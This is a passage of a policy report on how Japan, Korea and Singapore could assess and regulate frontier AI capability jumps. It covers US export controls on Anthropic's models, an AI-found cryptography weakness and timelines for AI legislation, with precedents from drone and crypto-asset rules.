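It is unclear which versions of Mythos the Korean members lost. Anthropic said the order did not affect any of its other models, which would seem to include the older Mythos Preview. But Hong reports that the order "effectively" blocked the Korean members from Mythos, without distinguishing between versions. The immediate practical loss was small, because the members had spent their ten days of access getting started and had not yet put the model to practical use.

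Korea's science ministry discussed the order on 15 June, three days after Washington issued it. An official said the ministry was still confirming the facts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. The ministry was also talking to other agencies through a group led by the National Security Office, but none of these bodies had any power over Washington's decision.

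On 22 June, with the order still in force, officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was about to make hackers much more dangerous, as Daily Maverick's *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) reports. Japan, Korea and Singapore do not belong to the alliance. Anyone could read the warning that day, but the members could also have shared secret evidence among themselves.

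Washington relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, day 14, it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes them as government-approved organisations. It is unclear whether any were Korean. On 30 June, day 18, the department withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

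This order lasted less than three weeks, but a future one could be harder on allies. In June, American customers also lost the models, which gave Anthropic and the government a strong reason to settle quickly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, which would reduce the pressure within the United States to end the restriction.

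### What Japan and Singapore could use

Japan's access during these months is harder to establish. The financial working group that first met in May included Anthropic's and OpenAI's Japanese subsidiaries, so officials could ask both companies questions, but that is not the same as testing their models. The July plan says the government will use "highly capable frontier AI" to look for flaws in its own important systems, but it does not name a model or a supplier.

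Japan sought more access in the autumn, after hackers stole data from dozens of companies and government agencies. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported in early November that Tokyo wanted American AI companies to share what they knew about software flaws. On 6 November the government announced a 10 billion yen (about $63 million) emergency package. It included a team of security experts at the industry ministry who would use AI to find weaknesses and work with AI developers from friendly nations, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026).

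Two weeks later, Google offered Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a model for security work, and to CodeMender, a tool that helps repair faulty code (Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*). The offer came 227 days after the Mythos announcement. Early access should help Japanese organisations defend themselves, but a bank that uses the model to check its own software is not assessing how dangerous the model would be if an attacker used it.

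Singapore's government had no access to Mythos Preview on 5 May. Louis Chua, a member of Parliament, had a question listed for the next day on whether the government knew of any Singapore banks that had access. MDDI (2026) referred Chua to its 5 May reply. Anthropic's expansion in June covered 15 countries, but it is unclear whether Singapore was one of them.

Even Britain's privileged access depended on Washington. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet the June order applied to British nationals too. In October, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with AISI until American authorities had assessed them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the institute would keep its early access, and said it already had Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had not been released to the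 public. Britain could get the policy reversed because it had an established institute and a close relationship with Washington. Japan, Korea or Singapore would have had less to lose from such a request, and probably less influence over it.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December, the three countries faced a warning about discoveries that only a small group could examine. American security agencies announced that several AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords secret as they cross the internet. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer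 methods designed to resist quantum computers.

Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems, and they withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

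Secrecy was reasonable here, since a published method would have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the weak systems. It also meant most governments had to act on trust. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies joined the public call for a faster switch (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

It is not publicly known whether the US government briefed Japan, Korea or Singapore in advance. The companies withheld their dates, so outsiders also cannot calculate how many days' head start the US government had.

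The Korean government responded publicly within two days. On 4 December, 파이낸셜뉴스's *AI發 암호 위협에 빅테크 경고…정부 "PQC전환 가이드라인 준비"(종합)* (2026) reported that the government was watching events closely, speeding up its plan to switch to post-quantum cryptography and preparing guidelines. Korean experts disagreed about the danger, and some thought a working attack was still remote. The government's response time for the guidelines can't be measured until it publishes them.

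Japan's government had already decided in November 2025 that it would in principle move to post-quantum cryptography by about 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, about eight years earlier. At talks in Washington that ended on 1 July, Japan had also agreed with the United States to speed up the switch and share more intelligence (*US, Japan Deepen Cyber Security Cooperation* (2026)). That agreement created a channel for early warnings to Japan, but it is not known whether the United States used it.

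Japan could probably check such a discovery quickly if someone showed it the method. Experts in the government's CRYPTREC programme have evaluated cryptography for more than two decades. CRYPTREC's annual report (2026) describes both work on the security of one of the new American standards and updated forecasts of how hard it will be to break two widely used kinds of encryption. These forecasts cannot account for a mathematical shortcut that its finders keep secret. In this case Japan had the experts but lacked the information, whereas with Mythos Preview it also needed the model and a good test.

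Singapore's reaction is unknown. The local press had covered the companies' announcement by 6 December, when AsiaOne published *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026). The companies had made clear that the new American standards were unaffected, so a Singaporean bank could list where it uses older encryption and begin replacing it, even without knowing which systems were weak. But without more detail it could not tell which systems to replace first, and a large bank may have thousands.

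### Agreements with developers

The most direct remedy is to agree on access before the next jump. Korea's case gives a rough estimate of the time this could save. If its institute had suitable tests ready and needed two weeks to run them, access on the day of the Mythos announcement would have let it finish its own assessment by day 14. With access on day 56, it would have finished on day 70 if there had been no interruption, or on day 99 if it had to start again when the American controls ended. A standing agreement could therefore have saved 56 days, or 85 if it had also protected Korea from the interruption.

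Access to a model before its announcement would save more time, perhaps as much as the 47 days between METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 and their publication. But every extra person who knows about an unreleased model makes a leak more likely.

These figures are upper limits. KISA's ten days in Glasswing produced nothing of practical use, so access helps only if the staff, computers and tests are ready. A government would also need an agreement with every leading developer, because it cannot know which company will make the next jump.

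No contract with Anthropic could have overridden the American order. To keep access during a restriction, Japan, Korea and Singapore would need an understanding with the United States that their institutes may continue using a model. The Commerce Department showed that it can make such a distinction when it granted an exception for trusted partners on 26 June, after 14 days. Approval in advance could have spared an ally that wait, or all 19 days of the restriction if the department would otherwise have left it out of the exception. The United States might reasonably refuse if it feared that a model could leak from a foreign institute, so the three countries would have to offer tight security.

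Japan's request for data on software flaws may be easier to grant than access to a model. Researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A power company told of the flaw at the start of that period could have up to 90 extra days to protect its systems. Whoever shares the flaw would have to trust the power company with a secret that is valuable to criminals, which is a good reason to begin with a few well-protected operators.

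### The network of safety institutes

Governments can use the international network to learn from institutes that already have access. Under its July plan, Japan relies on the network to exchange views with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI could also lend a partner its simulated company network, which might save the partner months of building one.

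Faster sharing of results would have saved less time in April. British test results on Mythos Preview were public by the time Japan's finance minister met the banks on day 17, so a private copy sent after the announcement could have saved 17 days at most. Japan then took another 24 days, until day 41, to issue its government-wide warning. This longer delay came after the evidence was public, so an earlier report from London would not have shortened it.

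The network could be more useful before an announcement, or when a developer never publishes. A member could tell the others that a model had crossed a certain level on an agreed test, without revealing how. In the cryptography case, even a short confidential notice would have let Tokyo and Singapore start listing their older encryption earlier, soon after Washington learned of the problem. But AISI gets its access from American companies, and the White House's reported request in October suggests that Washington could easily stop such notices. If AISI passed on results without permission, it might lose its access.

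### Domestic models

The June order strengthened Korean calls for "sovereign AI", models that a country builds and controls itself. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wrote that such incidents "can continue to happen at any time" and that Korea needed its own capabilities in reserve. Choi Byungho, a professor at Korea University, expected the United States to use AI models as bargaining chips. Korea already had a programme to develop independent models, with SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies among the developers. Japan's July plan also aims to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company".

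A domestic model is useful as a backup when a foreign supplier disappears. In June it could have covered the 19 days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5, if it had been good enough at finding flaws. KISA's results with Opus 4.7 suggest that a model some way behind the frontier can already do valuable defensive work. A domestic model does not help a country learn sooner what a foreign one can do, because testing a Korean model reveals little about an American one. Lee Jinwon, chief technology officer of the Korean chip company HyperAccel, cautioned that catching up with the United States and China takes enormous amounts of computing equipment. Developing domestic models will therefore take years and still depend partly on imported chips.

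A cheaper protection against losing a single supplier is to manage several models and switch between them, as Japan's plan would have government systems do. In June the American order named only Anthropic's two newest models, and GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated intrusion. A Korean company with a working OpenAI account could have moved its defensive work to GPT-5.5 within a day or two and kept working for most of the 19 days. A government would have to fall back on domestic models, or on foreign ones it had already downloaded, only if Washington restricted every advanced American model at once.

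## How long AI legislation takes in each country

Better access to foreign models would help Japan, Korea and Singapore judge a capability jump, but each would need a new law to stop a release. All three parliaments can pass a bill within days if nearly everyone agrees, but officials usually need far longer to write the bill and settle disputes over it. After the vote, companies often get months to prepare.

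### Korea's path from first bill to binding duties

Members of Korea's National Assembly first proposed a general AI law in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Assembly had not passed one when its term ended in May 2024. Under Korea's constitution, unfinished bills lapse at the end of a term, so the new Assembly had to start again. Its members filed 19 AI bills, and the science committee merged these into one, which it approved unanimously, according to the Korean law firm Yulchon.

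| Stage of the AI Basic Act | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| New Assembly's term begins | 30 May 2024 | – |
| Science committee approves the merged bill | 26 November 2024 | 180 |
| Judiciary committee approves it | 17 December 2024 | 21 |
| Full Assembly passes it | 26 December 2024 | 9 |
| Assembly sends it to the acting president | 10 January 2025 | 15 |
| Promulgation | 21 January 2025 | 11 |
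| Act takes effect | 22 January 2026 | 366 |

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, between the two committee votes, and the Assembly impeached him 11 days later, but this hardly delayed the bill. *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that 260 of the 264 members voting approved it. The parties took more than four years to agree, but the Assembly then needed only 30 days to get from the first committee vote to the final vote.

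Korean laws typically take effect 20 days after promulgation, but the National Assembly gave the AI Basic Act a year. The Ministry of Science and ICT needed the whole year to finish the enforcement decree, and the first draft took 230 days. If the act had taken effect sooner, companies would have had legal duties before they had the details they needed to comply.

### Amendments that promote AI

The Assembly passed the first amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the original had taken effect. The amendment merged nine bills by cross-party agreement, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*. The government promulgated it 21 days later. Provisions that needed no further rules, such as the reorganisation of the presidential AI committee, took effect on 22 January 2026. The rest needed an amended decree and took effect on 21 July, 203 days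 after the vote.

That decree explains part of the gap. Shin & Kim report that the ministry accepted comments on its draft from 21 May to 19 June. The draft then still had to go through regulatory and legal review and the Cabinet. The ministry had therefore spent four months preparing the draft before the public saw it.

A second amendment requires organisations that create training data in government projects to share it through a national platform called AI Hub, with exceptions for trade secrets, privacy, copyright and national security. ZDNet Korea and 파이낸셜뉴스 both reported on 13 October 2026 that it had "passed", meaning that the Cabinet had approved it. Both expected it to take effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation. Promulgation must therefore have been due in October, so the Assembly must have voted already. Anyone timing Korean legislation has to check which body a headline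 refers to, because the Cabinet can consider a bill before it reaches the Assembly or after the Assembly has passed it.

Korea completed other AI legislation in 2026. On 9 June it promulgated a special act on AI data centres that speeds up permits and exempts some sites from a review of their effect on the power grid. Nine days later the ministry announced the first meeting of a group to prepare the detailed rules (강, 2026, *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차…“AI 3강 도약”*). On 20 August the Assembly amended the privacy law so that developers can, under certain conditions, use lawfully collected personal data to build AI (Newspim, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다…개보법 개정안 국회 통과*).

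All four laws make it easier to build, buy or use AI, and none is about controlling frontier models. The reason is probably more political than procedural. Few people oppose a bill that offers permits, data or subsidies, but a safety bill has to pass despite objections from the companies it would bind.

### Where the Korean safety bills stand

Members filed nine further amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026. They include the bill that would let the state designate high-risk models and the one on AI agents' permissions. Another, which Chae Hyun-il and 11 others filed on 21 July, would require public bodies to run a security review before using AI and to control which systems the AI can access. Others would relax the labelling rules or protect workers whose managers use AI to assign tasks.

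When 안 listed the bills on 7 August, seven had gone to the science committee and two were still open for public comment. The designation bill was four days old, so it was probably one of those two. None had reached a committee vote, the slowest step for the AI Basic Act.

The Assembly's rules do little to explain a long wait. A committee must normally wait 15 days after receiving an amendment before considering it, and the judiciary committee must then wait another five. Either committee can vote to skip its wait if the matter is urgent. The timetable is not much of an obstacle either. The regular session opened on 1 September for 100 days, with a sitting to vote on bills two days later, according to the Electronic Times. Unfinished bills carry over to the next session, so members have until the Assembly's term ends in May 2028 to pass these bills.

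Korea also has a formal "fast track" for bills that a committee is blocking. Under the rules in force when the AI Basic Act passed, such a bill could still take up to 330 days to reach a vote. The procedure helps a majority overcome opponents, but it is too slow for a government that wants a law within weeks.

### The framework of 6 November

Korea's presidential committee on AI strategy tried to bring order to this legislation on 6 November 2026. Members and the government had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in the roughly 29 months since the current National Assembly began, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) puts the monthly rate at about 4.7 times that of the previous Assembly. Many of these bills may mention AI only in passing, but each ministry and committee still has to check whether its own bills overlap with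 the others.

The committee adopted a framework under which ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or change the rules under it, before they propose a separate statute. The framework allows separate laws for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act doesn't cover, and for areas where speed matters to industry, such as data centres. The committee prefers that ministries clarify companies' existing duties rather than add new ones.

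It also promises fast legislation when misuse of AI has created a real risk to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. Whether a capability jump would qualify depends on what counts as a real risk. If a new model could break into hospitals' systems, a cautious official could call the risk real before anyone used the model, while a stricter one could wait for an attack. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) summarises the principle as an immediate response when harmful effects occur, which is closer to the stricter reading.

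Even on the generous reading, the framework sets no deadline for fast legislation, and it cannot bind the Assembly or shorten any stage of the Assembly's process. In practice, it can speed up drafting, because a ministry that knows it should amend the AI Basic Act can start writing on the first day instead of arguing with other ministries about whose law to use.

At the same meeting the committee created seven task forces. One has until March 2027 to prepare a method for diagnosing AI security and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery at AI data centres. Another, on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), has until June 2027 to identify ten tasks to add to Korea's AI action plan. That deadline is more than a year after the Mythos announcement, and any tasks that need a statute would then have to go through the Assembly.

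### Japan's AI bill took 89 days in the Diet

Japan's Cabinet approved the bill for the AI Promotion Act in February 2025, after its expert panels studied the subject for about seven months.

| Stage of the AI Promotion Act | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approves the bill and submits it to the Diet | 28 February 2025 | – |
| House of Representatives passes it | 24 April 2025 | 55 |
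| House of Councillors passes it | 28 May 2025 | 34 |
| Promulgation | 4 June 2025 | 7 |
| Act comes fully into force | 1 September 2025 | 89 |

The whole process took 185 days in Japan and 602 in Korea, counting Korea's from the start of the new Assembly's term. This difference makes Japan's procedure look faster than it is. The Japanese Act has no penalties, so companies had little to oppose and officials had few detailed rules to prepare. The amendment that the government outlined in November 2026 would create duties, orders and penalties, so its pace will probably be closer to that of the Korean law.

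Timing matters more in Japan than in Korea because the Diet does not sit all year. Its ordinary session normally opens in January and lasts 150 days, though the Diet can extend it once. The budget takes up much of the time until the end of March. If a bill is still pending when the session closes, it lapses unless the house considering it votes to carry it over. The Cabinet often calls an extraordinary session in the autumn, but a proposal that is ready in July may still have to wait months.

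The government's plan for reforming the AI Act was due by the end of 2026, so the ordinary session of 2027 is the first realistic opportunity to amend it. If the Cabinet submits the bill on 25 January 2027 and the Diet again takes 89 days, the bill would pass on 24 April and be promulgated around 1 May. A clause in the bill could bring it into force that day. If companies get 89 days to prepare, as they did in 2025, the new duties would begin on 29 July 2027, 478 days after the Mythos announcement.

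July would be an early start for a law of this kind. Japan's act on competition in smartphone software, which mainly affects Apple and Google, passed on 12 June 2024 and came fully into force on 18 December 2025, more than 18 months later. Officials used the time to decide which companies it covered and to write detailed rules. They would have to settle similar questions for the AI amendment, including how capable a model must be before the duties apply. If that took as long, the duties would not begin until the autumn of 2028.

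The Diet can also act much faster. On 10 March 2020, the government submitted an amendment extending its influenza emergency law to COVID-19. Both houses had passed it by 13 March, and it took effect the next day. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had asked opposition leaders to cooperate before the government submitted it. The amendment was also very short because the older law already set out the powers, agencies and procedures.

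### Ordinary and urgent bills in Singapore

Singapore's Parliament has one chamber, and the governing People's Action Party holds 87 of its 97 elected seats, so the government rarely risks losing a vote. A minister introduces a bill at its first reading. Members debate its principles at the second reading, normally at a later sitting, then examine the clauses in committee and take a final vote at the third reading. The Presidential Council for Minority Rights checks most bills for discrimination against racial or religious groups. The president then assents, and the government sets the date the law takes effect.

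Singapore's Cybersecurity Act went through these stages without being rushed. The government consulted the public on a draft in the summer of 2017 and introduced the bill on 8 January 2018. Parliament passed it 28 days later, on 5 February, but most of the Act did not take effect until 31 August, 207 days after that. The government needed that time to prepare regulations and tell the owners of essential systems what to expect. The process took nearly eight months from the bill's introduction, even though Singapore's government firmly controls Parliament.

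Singapore's government can obtain a certificate of urgency for a bill, which allows Parliament to take all three readings in one sitting. The minority rights council then examines the law after it has passed. The best-known recent example is the COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong announced the closure of most workplaces on 3 April 2020. Parliament received and passed the bill on 7 April, and the president assented the same day. Health restrictions under the Act began immediately. Its scheme to protect people and firms that could not fulfil their contracts began on 20 April, after officials had worked out how to run it.

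The government had been drafting parts of the one-day law before the bill reached Parliament, and the contract scheme, which needed new procedures, started 13 days after the shop closures. An AI testing law would resemble the contract scheme more than the closures, because someone would have to decide who tests the models, what counts as a pass and how a developer can appeal.

### Rules and orders that need no vote

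Governments can avoid parliament if an existing law lets them write binding rules. Each country has its own requirements for consulting the public first.

| Instrument | Usual notice | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Korean enforcement decree | 40 days for comments | The ministry can shorten or skip the comment period |
| Korean ministerial notice | 20 days | 10 days |
| Japanese cabinet order or ministerial ordinance | 30 days | The ministry can skip the comment period |
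| Singaporean regulation or Monetary Authority notice | No general legal minimum, though agencies often consult for about a month | Same day |
| AI guideline in any of the three | No fixed period in practice | Same day |

Ministries already treat these periods as somewhat flexible. Korea's science ministry gave the public 29 days to comment on the July decree instead of 40. Korean rules that restrict rights or impose duties should also take effect at least 30 days after promulgation, except in urgent cases. A ministry that claimed urgency at every stage could put a decree into force within days, but a company could challenge the decree in court by arguing that the emergency was not real.

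How much a government can do by decree, order or notice depends on how much power its parliament has delegated. Korea's has delegated the most. The government could lower the compute threshold by decree, bringing more models under the safety duty, and the minister could set out by notice what a risk assessment must contain. Japan's AI Promotion Act leaves no company duties for a cabinet order to fill in, and a cabinet order cannot create duties on its own, so Japan has no AI-specific instrument between a guideline and a new statute. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority's notices bind only financial firms.

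Constitutional emergency powers are a poor substitute for legislation. Korea's president can issue orders with the force of law in a war, a disaster or a grave economic crisis, but only if there is no time to convene the National Assembly. The orders lapse if the Assembly later refuses to approve them. Kim Young-sam used such a power in August 1993 to ban bank accounts under false names, because advance notice would have let people move their money. That is a fair precedent for cases that require secrecy, but responding to a publicly announced AI model would not require it. After the martial law of December 2024, any Korean president would also hesitate to govern by emergency order.

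Japan's constitution gives the Cabinet no general power to legislate in an emergency. The Disaster Countermeasures Basic Act allows emergency cabinet orders when the Diet is not sitting, but only for a few economic matters such as rationing and price controls. In Singapore, the president can proclaim an emergency if there is a grave threat to the country's security or economic life, and can then issue ordinances until Parliament sits. Since Parliament can pass a law in one day, the government would have little reason to use that power.

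### A decision on 1 February

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 each government decides that developers must submit their most advanced models for independent testing before releasing them in the country. No existing law in any of the three countries requires this, so each would need a statute.

The calculation assumes that officials in each country can write the bill in two weeks and have it ready on 15 February, that parliament is sitting, and that the main parties support the bill. In Korea it also assumes that a friendly member of the Assembly files the bill, because a ministry would normally have to publish its own bill for 40 days first. None of the three constitutions sets a minimum number of days for debating an urgent bill, so the dates for Singapore and Japan are based on what their parliaments did in 2020. The Korean date allows one day each for the science committee, the judiciary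 committee, the full Assembly and the Cabinet.

| Country | Earliest date in force | What has to happen | Date at an ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 15 February 2027 (day 14) | Certificate of urgency, with all readings and the president's assent in one day | 8 October 2027, following the Cybersecurity Act |
| Japan | 19 February 2027 (day 18) | Both houses repeat the four-day timetable of March 2020 | 19 August 2027, following the AI Promotion Act |
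| Korea | 19 February 2027 (day 18) | Both committees waive their waiting periods, and the law begins on promulgation | April 2028, following the AI Basic Act to promulgation, then six months to prepare |

The Korean law could take effect in mid-April if the only delays were the committees' waiting periods and the usual 30 days that companies get after promulgation. That is about ten weeks after the decision and roughly a year earlier than at the ordinary pace. Most of the difference is time for argument, which no change to the Assembly's procedures would remove.

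The weakest assumption is that drafting takes two weeks. Japan's working group took 30 days to get from its first meeting to the outline of a bill, and the outline left open which models it would cover. For a testing law, officials would have to settle that question and also decide whether a minor update counts as a new release, what happens to models already on sale, and whether the law applies to a model that someone abroad publishes for anyone to download. If drafting took 90 days instead of 14, every date in the table would be 76 days later.

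The 2020 laws are also optimistic precedents for the speed of AI legislation. Both relied on existing institutions, and governments could justify the hurry by pointing to patients in hospital. After a capability jump, the harm may still be a forecast based on test results that most members of parliament have not read. Opponents could reasonably ask for hearings, and developers would have time to lobby. Even the alarm over Mythos Preview did not lead Japan, Korea or Singapore to pass a law quickly.

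A law could also take effect in February before anyone was able to carry it out. Even an evaluator with tests ready can take two weeks to assess one model. Developers would have to queue, so the duty would work as a temporary ban on new models. If a government wanted such a ban during an emergency, it would be simpler and more honest to legislate for a short suspension with an expiry date, and to write the testing rules while it lasted.

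While a bill was being prepared, each government could use weaker tools. On 1 February, all three could ask developers to volunteer for tests, and Singapore's financial regulator could order banks not to deploy an untested model. Korea could extend its safety duty to more models by decree, but the decree could not require an independent test before a model's release. If officials had a draft ready on 15 February and then took 61 days, as they did for the July amendment, the decree would take until about 17 April.

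Passing legislation before a jump would save the most time. If Japan's amendment leaves the capability threshold to a cabinet order, a future government could extend the duties to a new kind of model without waiting for the Diet to sit, after a 30-day comment period or sooner in an emergency. Korea has been able to change its compute threshold this way since January 2026, and could do the same for capability if it first amended the Act's criteria for high-performance AI.

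## Earlier responses to drones and crypto-assets

Drones and crypto-assets (digital tokens such as Bitcoin, which people can trade without a bank) both spread before Japan, Korea and Singapore had many rules for them. From 2014, the three governments had to respond to stray drones, thefts and bankruptcies. Their fastest binding order was issued on the day of the event it addressed, and their slowest new law took more than three years. These cases help to check how much time a government saves by legislating in advance.

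### The drone on the Prime Minister's roof

On 22 April 2015, staff found a small drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the Prime Minister's office in Tokyo. Its owner, a protester against nuclear power, had landed it there unnoticed about two weeks earlier. The owner surrendered, and police made an arrest on 25 April for obstructing business, an ordinary offence under the Penal Code. The aviation law did not regulate drones, so the government had no comparable power over other drone owners.

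The relevant ministries met two days after the find. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2015), they compared existing laws with rules under consideration abroad. They then set up one subcommittee on guarding important buildings and another on rules for flying drones. On 12 May, day 20, they adopted a plan, *小型無人機に関する当面の取組方針* (2015). By then they had asked important buildings and large venues to tighten security, asked crop sprayers to use drones properly, and warned people about posting drone footage online. They also intended to ask manufacturers and shops to tell buyers where they could not fly drones. Compliance with all of these requests was voluntary.

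The binding rules came in a short bill of 14 July, day 83. The transport ministry's *航空法の一部を改正する法律案について* (2015) calls it an emergency measure that sets only basic rules for flying. Operators would need permission to fly near airports or over densely populated areas. Without special approval, they would have to fly in daylight, keep the drone in sight, and stay away from people and property. The ministry left drone design, pilot skills and the regulation of drone businesses for later, and Japan did not introduce compulsory registration and pilot licences until 2022.

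The Diet passed the bill on 4 September, day 135. The law had to take effect within three months of its promulgation on 11 September, and the transport ministry chose 10 December, almost the last day available. The whole process took only 232 days, partly because the bill avoided the hardest questions. But its simple rules also applied to people who had caused no trouble. *航空法一部改正に伴う農林業用無人航空機の取り扱いについて* (2016), an article for crop protection specialists, explains that the law covered every unmanned aircraft of 200 grams or more. Farmers who had long sprayed their fields with unmanned helicopters now needed permission in advance.

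Some of the work also came before the 232 days. On 9 March, 44 days before the find, transport officials discussed drones and the aviation law with a government working group on special economic zones. The agenda item was relaxing the rules so that companies could try out new uses, but the officials who would write the emergency bill had already begun thinking about the subject.

Members of the Diet prepared a separate bill to ban flights over the Prime Minister's office and similar buildings. It addressed the April incident more directly than the aviation bill but did not take effect until 7 April 2016 (day 351).

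### Singapore legislated before a serious drone incident

Singapore's government introduced its Unmanned Aircraft (Public Safety and Security) Bill on 13 April 2015, nine days before the find in Tokyo. Parliament passed it on 11 May, and it took effect on 1 June, 49 days after its introduction.

No serious incident had occurred in Singapore by then. Transport Minister Lui Tuck Yew told Parliament that none of the more than 20 incidents since April 2014 had injured anyone or damaged property (Malay Mail, 2015). Two drones had fallen onto train tracks, one of them two days before the vote, but no train was delayed. Singapore therefore acted after a series of near misses, while Japan's government needed something more serious before it acted.

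The government also had a deadline, because Singapore was about to host the Southeast Asian Games in June and the bill let ministers ban drones over the venues. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's announcement, *Enhancing the Regulatory and Permit Framework for Safe and Responsible Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), describes the new rules as interim steps. A committee led by the transport ministry was still working on a fuller framework.

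Officials also built on existing laws. In *Unmanned Aircraft (Public Safety and Security) Bill*, the opposition MP Giam (2015) pointed out that an order already banned drone flights within 5 kilometres of an aerodrome. The bill mainly amended two older acts, on air navigation and public order. It required permits for drones over 7 kilograms and for commercial flights, and banned dangerous cargo. The amended *Air Navigation Act* also empowered the authorities to intercept drones in flight.

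Giam supported the bill but worried, reasonably, that businesses had too little time to get permits. CAAS (2015) opened its application website on 2 June and expected a typical application to take two weeks, so a wedding photographer who applied on the first day might have had to stop work until mid-June. Giam also doubted that permits would deter terrorists, since they mainly restrain people who obey the law.

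The first major disruption came four years later, in June 2019, when drones near Changi Airport affected about 60 flights. That November, Lam (2019) told Parliament in *Opening Speech by Senior Minister of State for Transport* that the usual maximum fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars had "obviously not served as a deterrent". The government proposed prison terms of up to ten years for endangering life with a drone, and was preparing to register every drone above 250 grams. The early law had not prevented the disruption, but it let the government respond by raising penalties in an existing system. The aviation authority had approved 2,322 permits for particular flights or series of flights in 2018 alone, so it already knew who many of the lawful operators were.

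### Mt. Gox and the minister with no regulator

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that was once the world's largest Bitcoin exchange, filed for bankruptcy protection on 28 February 2014 (熊野, 2014, *ビットコイン考*). Hundreds of thousands of bitcoins belonging to customers were missing.

Reporters had asked Finance Minister Taro Aso that morning who should deal with Bitcoin. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by Taro Aso, Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Finance* (2014), he did not know whether it was a matter for the Ministry of Finance, the Financial Services Agency, the Consumer Affairs Agency or the police. He had expected an exchange to fail eventually, but not so soon. Four days later he still could not say which body was responsible. On 7 March he added the industry ministry to the candidates and said that Bitcoin trading might count as gambling.

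Aso also estimated that only about 1,000 of the victims were Japanese, compared with tens of thousands of foreigners. That probably reduced the pressure to act. The Cabinet did not approve a bill until 4 March 2016, 735 days after the bankruptcy filing, and by then it had another reason to act. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by Taro Aso, Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Finance* (2016) records that the G7 countries wanted rules to stop terrorists from raising money with virtual currencies. Aso hoped the Diet would pass the bill before Japan hosted the G7 summit in late May.

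The Diet passed the law on 25 May, the day before the summit opened, and the government promulgated it on 3 June (横山, 2016, *FinTech、仮想通貨などを巡る銀行法等改正法、成立*). It took effect on 1 April 2017, day 1,128. The bill was before the Diet for only 82 of those days. Most of the delay came before there was a bill, while officials worked out what Bitcoin was and who should regulate it.

### Coincheck, where the order came the same day

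Under the 2017 law, exchanges had to register with the government, check customers' identities and keep customers' money separate from their own. The Financial Services Agency could demand reports, inspect an exchange and order it to improve. In August 2017 the agency set up a monitoring team of about 30 people, including specialists in computer systems and money laundering.

On 26 January 2018, hackers stole tokens worth 58 billion yen from the exchange Coincheck. The agency's *仮想通貨交換業者に対するこれまでの対応等* (2018), a briefing paper from that April, puts the number of victims at about 260,000 and lists the government's actions:

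| Date | Day | Action | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2018 | 0 | Warning to all exchanges about intruders | Warning |
| 26 January | 0 | Coincheck must report what happened | Binding order |
| 29 January | 3 | Coincheck must improve its business | Binding order |
| 30 January | 4 | Other exchanges asked to check their systems | Request |
| 1 February | 6 | The same exchanges must report on their systems | Binding order |
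| 2 February | 7 | Inspectors enter Coincheck | Inspection |
| 8 March | 41 | Coincheck receives a second improvement order | Binding order |

The entries for 30 January and 1 February concern the same subject. The agency first asked exchanges to examine their own security and report back, then ordered them to do so two days later. The initial request, a form of soft law, let the exchanges start slightly sooner, and the order made the review mandatory. Japan's government could not have followed a request with an order after the Mythos announcement, because the AI Promotion Act gives it no power to issue orders.

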